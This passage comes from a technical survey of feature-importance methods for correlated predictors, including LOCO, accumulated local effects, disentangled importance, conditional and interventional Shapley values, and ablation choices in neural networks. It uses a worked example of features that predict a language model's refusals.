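Even normalized LOCO needs a good model. In another simulation with 21 correlated predictors, Verdinelli and Wasserman found that standard random forests underestimated it, and did so more as the correlation increased. They got much better estimates by first fitting a linear regression and then training the forest on the residuals.

### When redundancy should lower a score

Reyero Lobo and colleagues question whether importance scores should always be free of the effects of correlation. Suppose an analyst predicts house prices from the number of rooms, the floor area and the neighborhood. Rooms and floor area provide overlapping information, while the neighborhood provides separate information. If the analyst wants to know what each feature uniquely contributes, there is good reason to lower the scores of the first two. If the analyst only wants to know which features are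 useful for prediction, lowering their scores may be inappropriate, because both features are useful.

They therefore propose a single minimal axiom, which requires a feature to score zero if and only if it is independent of Y given the other features. To keep this well defined, they assume that no feature is an exact function of the others. If Y is a function of the features plus independent noise, their axiom and Verdinelli and Wasserman's functional dependence axiom assign zero to the same features, so the disagreement is about how large the other scores should be. In the running example, LOCO and both of its corrected versions give X₂ a score of 0, and the choice among them affects only X₁'s score.

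The purpose of the score can settle that choice. The low LOCO score is the relevant one if a developer already monitors X₂ and wants to know whether also monitoring X₁ would help predict refusals. If the developer plans to change X₁ directly, the squared coefficient is a better guide, because LOCO would badly understate the effect.

Another option is to score correlated features as a group. Dropping X₁ and X₂ together removes all the information about Y, so the pair has a LOCO score of 1 even though the individual scores are 0.19 and 0. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, adding the features most correlated with it one at a time, and plotting the score of the growing group. A steep rise shows that the group carries information not reflected in the first feature's score, but it doesn't show which members of the group the output depends on.

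### Accumulated local effects

An analyst can also avoid both extrapolation and the discount for redundancy by making only small changes to real data points. This is the idea behind accumulated local effects (ALE), which *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* turns into an importance score. For X₁, the steps are:

1. Divide the range of X₁ into intervals that contain equal numbers of data points.
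2. For each data point, compute the model's prediction with X₁ at the upper end of its interval and again at the lower end, leaving the other features unchanged. The difference is the local effect.
3. Average the local effects within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, which produces a curve showing how the prediction changes with X₁.
5. Take the variance of this curve over the data.

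For a linear model, each local effect is the coefficient times the interval's width, so the curve is a straight line and the score is βⱼ² times the feature's variance. In the running example, X₁ scores 1 and X₂ scores 0. X₂ also scores close to 0 in the flexible model, because small changes rarely move a data point out of the region where the model returns X₁. Under ordinary permutation, X₂ scores 0.39 in that model.

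Averaging in step 3 can hide interactions. If raising X₁ increases the output for half of the data points and decreases it for the other half, the averages may be close to zero. To capture these interactions, the paper also links individual local effects from one interval to the next. This produces many curves instead of one, and the paper uses the variance across all of them. Linking the effects in order of size works well for smooth models but exaggerates noise in jagged ones such as random forests. Linking data points with similar values of the other features reduces this problem.

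In the paper's tests, ALE scores ranked features similarly to permutation and Shapley methods when the fitted model extrapolated well, and more reliably than those methods when it did not. ALE scores also took much less computation.

The scores need not add up to the variance of the output, and the paper defends this. Suppose two features have equal coefficients and a strong negative correlation. They nearly cancel on ordinary data, so the output hardly varies. If their scores were positive and had to sum to this small variance, both would be close to zero, even though changing either feature alone would change the output.

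ALE describes the fitted model, which limits what it can show about correlated features. If X₁ and X₂ are exact copies, one model might compute X₁ and another (X₁ + X₂)/2, and the two would make identical predictions on all the data. The ALE scores would be 1 and 0 for the first model but 0.25 and 0.25 for the second.

### Disentangled feature importance

Du and colleagues start from a different goal. They want to describe how predictive information is spread over correlated measurements, so they do not want to discount a feature for sharing its information with others. Their method, disentangled feature importance (DFI), has three steps:

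1. *Transport.* Convert the features X into new coordinates Z that are independent of one another. The conversion uses optimal transport, a method for turning one probability distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible on average.
2. *Score.* Compute the LOCO score of each new coordinate. Because the coordinates are independent, correlation cannot distort these scores, and the analyst can replace a coordinate with a random draw without creating impossible combinations.
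3. *Map back.* Credit each original feature with a share of every coordinate's score. The share is the square of the rate at which the feature changes when the coordinate changes.

For normal features and the usual squared-distance cost, the calculation is short. At a correlation of 0.9, the features in the running example become

X₁ = 0.847·Z₁ + 0.531·Z₂ and X₂ = 0.531·Z₁ + 0.847·Z₂.

Since Y equals X₁, the scores of Z₁ and Z₂ are 0.847² = 0.718 and 0.531² = 0.282. Mapping them back gives X₁ a score of 0.718 × 0.718 + 0.282 × 0.282 = 0.595, and X₂ a score of 0.282 × 0.718 + 0.718 × 0.282 = 0.405. The two scores sum to 1, the variance of Y. In linear models with normal features, the method reproduces a classical way of dividing R² among correlated predictors.

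| Score | X₁ (ρ = 0.9) | X₂ (ρ = 0.9) | X₁ (ρ = 0.99) | X₂ (ρ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Normalized LOCO | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Accumulated local effects | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

DFI is the only score in the table that credits X₂. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that it can therefore inflate the importance of irrelevant features and lead to false discoveries. Du and colleagues reply that a high DFI score means only that a feature carries predictive information, and they recommend LOCO or conditional permutation for choosing features. On their reading, 0.405 is a reasonable score for X₂, since a monitor attached to it would predict refusal well. But the score does not measure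 a causal effect, because it is the same in versions A and B.

Du and colleagues tested DFI in four simulations with 2,000 data points, using random forests as the predictive model. In the first, Y was 5X₁ plus noise, and X₁ had a correlation of 0.8 with X₂. DFI gave X₁ at least 16 of the 25 units of explainable variance and gave X₂ a smaller share. These shares are close to the 17 and 8 that the linear formula implies. The LOCO score of X₁ fell, as expected. Its normalized LOCO score should have stayed at 25 but also fell, probably because of the bias of standard forests that Verdinelli and Wasserman had described.

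The next two simulations used curved relationships. When Y depended on the cosines of two correlated features, DFI divided the credit equally between them, and its total stayed close to the explainable variance. The LOCO variants and the Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders of inclusion, were much lower. When the features interacted, DFI ranked them in the order its theory predicts but somewhat underestimated their scores. These tests mostly show that the estimates match the quantity DFI defines, but they can't show that this is the right quantity.

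In the last simulation, Y depended only on X₁, and X₂ was three times the square of X₁ plus noise. The LOCO variants gave almost all the credit to X₁, while DFI and the Shapley values also credited X₂. X₂ does carry some information about the size of X₁, but none about its sign. Du and colleagues nonetheless say their method does not fit this case well, because a simple transport map cannot fully separate features related by a curve.

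The scores also depend on the choice of transport, because there are many ways to convert correlated features into independent coordinates. An analyst has to choose the cost of moving points, the distribution of the new coordinates, and the amount of smoothing. Smoothing makes the solution unique and easier to compute. Du and colleagues acknowledge that each choice defines a different score, and they recommend reporting the choice and checking how much the results change under other choices.

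The choice of map can even reverse a ranking. Du and colleagues' framework also covers the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, which builds the new coordinates one at a time, so that each contains only what the earlier ones leave unexplained. In the running example, starting with X₁ gives scores of 1 for X₁ and 0.81 for X₂. Starting with X₂ gives 0.69 for X₁ and 0.81 for X₂, so X₁ ranks below X₂ even though Y equals X₁. The scores of identical features also depend on the map. The squared-distance map gives X₁ and X₂ scores of 0.5 each, but in their own example of identical features, Du and colleagues use the shared value as one coordinate and pure noise as the other, which would give both features a score of 1.

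## Dividing credit with Shapley values

The LOCO score of X₁ is 0.19 because it measures what X₁ adds for someone who already knows X₂. X₁ would add 1 for someone who knew neither feature. The Shapley value averages a feature's added contribution over every order in which an analyst could include the features, so it includes both cases. The result depends on how the analyst treats the features not yet included, and researchers have argued about that choice since 2019.

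### The formula and its axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be what the members of a group S could earn without the rest. If there are d members in total, the share of member j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S and j) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes j, and |S| is the size of S. The second bracket is what j adds by joining S. The first is the fraction of all orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S arrive before j. With three members, it is 1/3 if j arrives first or last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways to arrive second.

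Suppose translator A can earn $100 a day alone and translator B can earn $81, but together they still earn $100 because there is only $100 of work a day. If A arrives first, A adds $100 and B adds nothing. If B arrives first, B adds $81 and A adds $19. Averaging each translator's contribution over the two orders gives Shapley values of $59.50 for A and $40.50 for B.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties, often called axioms, that only this division satisfies:

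- *Efficiency.* The shares add up to the total.
- *Symmetry.* Two members who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- *Dummy player.* A member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- *Linearity.* If the group does two jobs, each member's share of the combined earnings is the sum of the member's shares from the two jobs.

When analysts apply the formula to a model, the features replace the members, and v(S) measures how much of the output the features in S account for. The output can be the prediction for a single input or the variance that predictions explain across all inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman show that when v(S) is explained variance, the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores from models with different sets of features. In the running example, X₁ alone explains all of the variance of Y, X₂ alone explains 0.81, and both together explain 1. These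 are the translators' figures divided by 100, so X₁ gets 0.595 and X₂ gets 0.405. Disentangled feature importance gave the same scores.

### Fairness among features

The second translator has a reasonable claim to $40.50, since that person could have done the work alone and earned $81. The same reasoning doesn't apply to X₂. The 0.81 measures how much of refusal an outside observer could predict from X₂, but in version A, where a common cause drives both features, the model never computes refusal from X₂. Verdinelli and Wasserman similarly object that most subsets of the features make poor models, so it is unclear why a feature's performance in those models should affect its importance in the full one.

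They also question efficiency. A group's earnings have to go to someone, but importance need not add up to a fixed total, especially when features interact. In version B, X₂ produces X₁, and X₁ produces refusal, so part of the total effect of X₁ is also an effect of X₂. A method whose scores must sum to the output can count that part only once, so it must give it to one feature or divide it between them.

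In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object to linearity, which they call additivity. They argue that adding two games has little meaning for most models, and they quote a game theory textbook that describes the axiom as "mathematically convenient". Without the axiom, though, the division is no longer unique. They illustrate its consequences with a model that multiplies d independent features, each with mean 0. If any feature is missing, the average output is 0, so each feature gets exactly 1/d of the prediction, even if one has a value of 100 and the others have values near 1.

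The dummy axiom applies to v, not to the model, so it doesn't guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets zero credit. Depending on how v is defined, such a feature can still raise v if it helps an analyst guess the output.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

A model needs a value for every feature, so an analyst who wants v(S) has to supply something for the features outside S. The *conditional* version averages the model's output over the values that the missing features tend to take when the known ones are as observed:

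v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The *interventional* version sets the known features and draws the missing ones from their usual distribution, whatever the known values imply about them:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

The missing features keep their correlations with one another but lose their correlations with the known features. Some papers call the conditional version observational and the interventional version marginal. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, and recommend that every study report which one it used. Many researchers do not choose between them deliberately. SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, originally defined v conditionally but approximated it by assuming independence, which amounts to the interventional version. Recent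 releases of its widely used tool for tree models use the interventional version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

The scores of 0.595 and 0.405 come from the conditional version of Shapley values. Under the interventional version, setting X₂ gives no information about X₁, so the average output is 0 whatever the value of X₂, and X₂ alone explains no variance. X₁ therefore gets all the credit, a score of 1, and X₂ gets 0.

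Verdinelli and Wasserman use an extreme case to show that the conditional version can give a large score to a feature with no effect. Let Y = γX₂ + γX₃ + … + γX_d plus noise, so that X₁ has no effect, and let all d features be identical copies with variance 1. X₁ then predicts Y as well as any other feature. They give its Shapley value as γ²d², but that is too large. The d − 1 features in the formula add up to γ(d − 1) times their common value, so the total explained variance is γ²(d − 1)². By symmetry and efficiency, each of the d copies gets an equal share, γ²(d − 1)²/d. With ten features and γ = 1, the total is 81 and X₁ gets 8.1, while the published formula would give it 100. The correction does not affect their point, because X₁ still gets as much as any feature in the formula.

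### X₂'s total effect in version B

Shapley values for a single input are easier to compare with effects. Suppose X₂ = 1 on some prompt. An analyst who learns this without having seen X₁ would predict a refusal score of 0.9, while one who has already seen X₁ would learn nothing more. The conditional Shapley value of X₂ is the average of these two contributions, 0.9 and 0, which is 0.45. The interventional value is 0. The total effect is 0 in version A and 0.9 in version B, so the interventional value is correct for A but misses the whole effect in B, and the conditional value is wrong for both.

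The 0.45 is also the compromise guess from the earlier lower bound. It appears here because, as Rozenfeld (2024) explains in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, the conditional Shapley value for two features averages the credit a feature would get if X₁ produced X₂ and the credit it would get if X₂ produced X₁. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation and that researchers should avoid it.

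*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a third definition of v. Like the interventional version, it sets the known features, but it then lets the other features respond as they would in reality. This requires knowing the causal structure. In version B, setting X₂ to 1 raises the average of X₁ to 0.9, whereas in version A it does not change X₁.

| Score of X₂ when X₂ = 1 | Version A | Version B |
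|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0 | 0.9 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Causal Shapley value, all orders | 0 | 0.45 |
| Causal Shapley value, causes before effects | 0 | 0.9 |

The causal Shapley value distinguishes the versions, but in version B it still gives X₂ only half of its total effect. X₁ comes first in half of the orders, and X₂ then adds nothing. Heskes and colleagues also consider using only orders in which causes come before their effects, which gives X₂ the full 0.9 and X₁ the rest of the output. This restriction drops the symmetry axiom and can make the scores depend on causal links of zero strength. In their example, a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is on. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4, but if the analyst merely declares that the first feature precedes the second, the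 scores become 0 and 1/2.

### The case for intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the conditional version answers the wrong causal question. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers entered into a program. Age and income are related in the world, but a user can change the age entered without changing the income. The entries cause the program's output, so finding the effect of one entry requires setting it and leaving the others at their usual distribution, which is the interventional version.

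Their simplest example has the same form as the running one. A program takes two binary inputs, X₁ and X₂, which are always equal, and returns X₁. It doesn't use X₂, but when both inputs are 1, the conditional version gives X₂ a credit of 1/4, half the amount by which the output exceeds its average. The interventional version gives X₂ a credit of 0.

This reasoning depends on the inputs being separate entries. It holds for a table of predictors, and for two features in the same layer of a network if an edit changes only one of them. It fails when one feature helps to compute another, as in version B. The name "interventional" is therefore misleading for features in different layers, because the calculation keeps the distribution of later features fixed even though the network would have updated them.

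### The case for conditioning

Aas and colleagues take v(S) to represent the best guess of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. Under squared error, that guess is the conditional average. On this view, the interventional version is a shortcut that assumes the features are independent, and it can be badly wrong when they aren't, even for a linear model. They developed several ways to estimate the conditional averages, and in simulations these came closer to the true Shapley values. But the simulations defined the "true" values as the conditional ones, so the results show how to compute the conditional version and don't help to decide between it and the interventional version.

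A stronger argument against the interventional version is that it combines values that never occur together, as ordinary permutation does, so it has the same extrapolation problem. Kumar and colleagues describe a model trained on X₁, X₂ and their product. Setting the first two while drawing the third at random creates inputs in which the third value isn't the product of the first two. They also cite researchers who built models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates, so the explanations hid the discrimination.

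Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to keep the intervention but discard unrealistic inputs. They set the known features, draw the others independently, and average only over combinations within a chosen region of realistic data. This protects the scores from manipulation outside the region, but the restriction can bring back some of the correlation. Suppose the region in the running example contains the points where X₁ and X₂ differ by less than 1.5. Setting X₂ to 1 then leaves only values of X₁ between −0.5 and 2.5, which average 0.49. X₂ gets a credit of about 0.24, even though Y equals X₁.

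### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each side is right for a different task. In their first experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the output changes when that feature is set to its average. The test does confirm that the conditional ranking would lead some applicants to change features that the bank's model hardly uses.

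In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues wanted to learn about biology. They used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a regression that tends to pick one predictor from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did, because it also gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. But the interventional ranking improved when they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated predictors. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional calculation.

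Chen and colleagues also found a use for crediting features that a model ignores. They trained a model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then included body mass index in the explanation. Conditional Shapley values gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with the features the model uses. Such credit can reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for a characteristic its developers deliberately excluded, such as race.

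For a language model, this distinction matches the earlier one between monitoring a feature (true to the data) and editing it (true to the model). It does not settle how to treat version B, where an attribution that is true to the model should count the effect that passes through X₁.

Kumar and colleagues criticize both versions. They show that conditional scores depend on how many copies of a feature the analyst lists. If the analyst adds X₃, an exact copy of X₂, to the running example, X₁ comes first in only a third of the orders. Its share of the explained variance falls from 0.595 to 0.46, while the two copies get 0.27 each. Together the copies now outrank X₁, even though the model is the same. With more copies, the score of X₁ approaches its LOCO score of 0.19. This matters for SAEs because the number of latents for one concept depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

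They object to the interventional version because of the extrapolation problem, and the product example counts against both versions. They add that even a correct Shapley value is a poor guide to action. For example, a model whose output is 2 − (x − 1)² reaches its maximum at x = 1. If x has a standard normal distribution, that input gets a positive score of 2, which may suggest that raising x further would increase the output.

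Conditioning does not make rankings reproducible either. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when two correlated features have the same causal role and equal coefficients, conditional Shapley values cannot give a ranking that is both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models. If the coefficients differ, they can separate the two features.

### Setting the context

The most recent proposal, *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), starts from a problem that better estimates of the conditional averages would not fix. Its example is a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. How much the patient eats is unrelated to whether they have diabetes. If the reading is 125, the probability of diabetes is about 81% for a patient who ate 30 units of carbohydrate,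 but about 3% for one who ate 60, because the larger breakfast explains most of the rise. The conditional Shapley value averages over contexts in which the glucose reading is known, so it treats a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes.

This is collider bias, a correlation that arises between two independent causes when an analyst fixes their common effect. Martin and Haufe avoid it by setting the context features instead of observing them. The contribution of feature j in context S becomes

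E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ],

where do(S) means that someone sets the features in S from outside. If a technician could set a patient's glucose to 125, the reading would say nothing about diabetes and breakfast would have nothing to explain away, so its score is 0. The feature under study is still only observed. If the method set that feature too, glucose would also score 0, because changing someone's glucose reading does not give them diabetes.

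The analyst has to know which variables cause which, and the method assumes that no common causes are missing from the list of variables. It also requires fitting two models for every context, which quickly becomes impractical. Martin and Haufe tested it on simulated data and on measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph. In the protein data, one protein had a slightly positive association with the target when considered alone. Ordinary Shapley values made that association mixed or negative, while the new scores kept it positive.

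Martin and Haufe make a good case that data alone cannot identify these distortions, but their score does not measure a total effect either. In version A, X₂ gets a score of 0.3 when X₂ = 1, even if the analyst lists the common cause C as a third feature, because observing X₂ by itself still helps predict refusal. Collider bias is also mainly a risk when the target causes the features, as when a researcher asks which activations indicate that a prompt is harmful. When the target is the model's own output, it cannot cause any feature in the same forward pass.

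### Whether separate effects add up

A network allows a more direct approach, which is to remove many combinations of features and record what the model does. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, did this with SAE latents. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token and proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the 16 to keep.
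2. Subtract the contributions of the others, fᵢdᵢ, from the activation. Everything else stays, including the SAE's reconstruction error, so keeping all 16 reproduces the original activation exactly.
3. Run the remaining layers and record a score for the behavior, such as the difference between the logits of a correct and an incorrect verb.
4. Repeat for 384 subsets. Use 256 of them to fit a model in which each latent has a fixed separate effect, and test its predictions on the other 128.

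The SAE additivity residual is the share of the variance that the best such sum fails to explain. A residual of 0 means that each latent adds the same amount whichever others are present. Each latent then gets the same credit in every order of inclusion, so averaging over orders with the Shapley formula makes no difference. In the earlier example, a request both asks for malware and contains a threat, and either feature is enough for a refusal. The residual there is 1/3, and the Shapley value gives each feature half the credit, while single ablations would give them none. The same pattern can arise when a backup component takes over.

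Ma and colleagues tested six simple behaviors, including copying a name, recalling a fact and comparing two numbers, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. They did not test refusal or sycophancy. The typical residual ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% across the 18 combinations of model and behavior, so the latents' separate effects explained most of the variation. Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations.

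The later layers respond almost linearly, but that only partly explains this result. As a control, the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that spanned the same subspace and had the same sum. The SAE's own latents had a lower residual than the mixtures in every case, but the gap varied widely, from 2.2% against 12% for verb agreement in Mistral to 6.5% against 6.6% for number comparison in the same model. However, the main tests used fairly late layers, which leave fewer remaining layers where the effects can interact. This is part of the reason the residual for name copying in Mistral was 18% at layer 8 but 2% at layer 24.

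Latents can be correlated even when the residual is low. In the running example, Y equals X₁, so it is perfectly additive, yet the conditional and interventional versions assign X₂ different credit. The experiment keeps or removes each latent independently of the others, so its scores, like those of the interventional version, do not account for how latents occur together on real text. Unlike the interventional version, the experiment lets all later layers respond, so its scores include effects that pass through later features.

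Steering effects added up much less well. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions under 1,024 combinations. The separate effects left 64% of the variance unexplained. Including pair effects reduced this to 39% and raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the combinations from 0.59 to 0.78. The cause of the larger residual is uncertain because the experiment differs from the earlier ones in several ways. Steering adds something to the activations instead of removing what was there, an edit at one layer can change what a later edit acts on, and each answer is either right or wrong. Whatever the cause, adding up separately measured effects would often have led someone to choose the wrong combination.

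## Ablation inside a network and unnatural activations

Ablation inside a network resembles permutation importance more than LOCO, because it doesn't refit the model. A model retrained without X₁ could still predict refusal from X₂ with an expected squared error of 0.19, but a network that loses X₁ while running can't learn to use X₂ instead. If the replacement value carries no information about the prompt, the network's expected squared error is at least 1.

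A network has one advantage over a table because its later layers run again after the edit. Shuffling X₂ in a table gave a score of 0 in both versions of the example. Setting X₂ to 0 inside the network still has no effect in version A, where nothing downstream uses X₂. In version B, the network recomputes X₁ without its main input, and the error is 0.81. Ablation therefore measures a total effect. Like permutation, though, it can put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces (an off-distribution activation). How often that happens depends on the replacement value.

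### What to put in the feature's place

Zero ablation sets a feature or component to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some set of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. It explains the difference between the two methods by splitting a head's output into its average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part.

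Resample ablation replaces the feature's value with its value on another prompt chosen at random, so it is the internal version of permutation importance. Counterfactual ablation also takes the value from another prompt, but one matched to the original, such as the same sentence with different names. Because the two prompts share most of their words, the new value still carries some information about the original. Optimal ablation uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least on average.

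The table gives the expected squared error in the output from applying these rules to X₁. X₁ has variance 1 throughout and mean 0 except in the fourth column.

| Replacement for X₁ | Question it answers | Y = X₁ | Y = X₁, mean of X₁ is 3 | Y = X₁² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the feature were absent? | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Mean | What if it had its average value on every prompt? | 1 | 1 | 3 |
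| Resampled | What if it responded to some other prompt? | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Optimal constant | How well can the model do without information from it? | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Resampled given X₂ | What does it add to X₂? | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.38 |

When the feature's mean is 3, nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation comes from shifting the feature and one-tenth from losing its information. When Y = X₁² and X₁ has mean 0, mean ablation makes the output 0 on every prompt, although the average output without ablation is 1. Replacing X₁ with the optimal constant, 1 or −1, gives the correct average output.

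### Which replacements keep a plausible state

On prompts where X₂ = 2, X₁ averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Setting X₁ to its overall mean of 0 puts it more than four standard deviations below its average for those prompts. On a prompt where X₂ = 0, the same replacement gives X₁ an ordinary value.

Resampling X₁ from its own distribution still produces unnatural activations. Each value drawn is one that X₁ takes on some real prompt, but it is drawn independently of X₂, so the correlation between the two features falls from 0.9 to 0. When X₂ = 2, only about 17% of draws land within two conditional standard deviations of 1.8, the mean of X₁ given that value of X₂.

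Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove more generally that repeatedly swapping single coordinates between natural states will produce some states outside the natural region, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose the region is a disk of radius r centered at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside. The coordinates of points spread evenly over a disk are uncorrelated, so swapping can produce unnatural states even when there is no correlation.

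To keep the state plausible, the experimenter could draw X₁ from the values it takes when X₂ = 2. This is conditional permutation again. It estimates twice the LOCO score, so it also lowers X₁'s score according to how much X₁ shares with X₂.

In a real network, this discount would be extreme. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine any one neuron's value almost exactly. A conditional draw would then return nearly the original value, and almost every neuron would score close to 0. They argue that it often makes no sense to require edits to stay on-distribution, because any edit large enough to matter is off-distribution.

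How unnatural the state becomes also depends on which features can change in response to the edit. If an experimenter resamples X₂ in version B, the network recomputes X₁ from the new value, and the pair keeps its correlation of 0.9. In version A, X₁ keeps its old value and the correlation disappears. In a language model, features in later layers can change, but features in the same layer and features at earlier tokens keep their old values.

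### The optimal constant

Li and Janson start by asking what the best performance is that the model could have achieved without the component. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm, *deletion*, which removes information that later layers need, and *spoofing*, which inserts false information. For example, setting X₁ to its value on a harmless prompt signals to later layers that there is nothing to refuse, which may conflict with what other features indicate. They want to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

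Their replacement is the constant

a\* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ],

where M(X) is the model's normal output on prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component set to a, and L is the loss between the two. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do better. Such a replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture can't be lower than that of the best constant in it. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

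They tested the method on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated each attention head and feed-forward block in turn. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampling. They interpret this to mean that most of what the older methods measured was spoofing.

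The rankings also changed with the ablation method. Li and Janson compared each method's rankings with those from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best of the earlier measures when suitable matched prompts exist. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

They also searched for circuits by keeping some connections and ablating the rest. With 1,000 connections kept, the loss under optimal ablation was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit for this task by hand. Under the other methods, automated search found smaller circuits with about 85% less loss than the hand-built one, which made the hand-built circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss.

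The lower losses follow from the method's definition, so they are not in themselves evidence for it. The agreement with counterfactual ablation is better evidence, though counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth. Li and Janson acknowledge that an optimised constant may bring out a mechanism the model did not previously use for the task. The best constant can also produce unnatural states. In the earlier flexible model, which uses X₂ only when X₂ is far from X₁, the optimal constant for X₂ is 0. This gives X₂ a score of 0.13, lower than the 0.39 from resampling, but X₂ has almost no influence on ordinary prompts.

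The result also depends on the set of prompts. If a researcher computes the constant from harmful prompts only, the constant is high because X₁ is high on all of them. The model keeps refusing, so X₁ looks unimportant. Mean ablation has the same weakness. Both methods measure how a feature distinguishes the prompts in the set, so a study of refusal needs to include harmless prompts too.

Simpler replacements are still common. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. The paper left optimal ablation to future work.

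### How much the choice changes the results

In some settings, the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used a gradient-based method to select the top 10% of components or neurons. Those selected on at least half of the examples formed the task's circuit. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

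Across the 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of whole components. For circuits made of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the selection method. The main conclusion was also the same under both kinds of ablation. Ablating a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did under zero ablation, and by 1.6 points more under mean ablation. For neuron circuits, the differences were 29.4 and 36.1 points, respectively.

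The method used to select the circuit mattered far more. Two gradient-based methods found component circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Li and Subramani ablated the same sets of units in both ways, so they did not test whether zero and mean ablation would rank and select units the same way.

Models differ partly because zero is a typical activation in only some of them. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of units involved in grammar. In five models where the average activations were very close to 0, the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, where the average activations were often not close to 0.

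The choice of ablation method can change the size of an effect without changing the overall pattern. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the neurons most important for language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 points when their activations were replaced with counterfactual values, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with means. Under all three methods, accuracy on other kinds of tasks fell by less than one point. The finding that these neurons are specialised for language is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the drop is not a property of the neurons alone.

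Rankings are less stable when components can compensate for one another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well single ablations identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.60 when ablation replaced activations with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values and 0.75 with means.

### Massive activations

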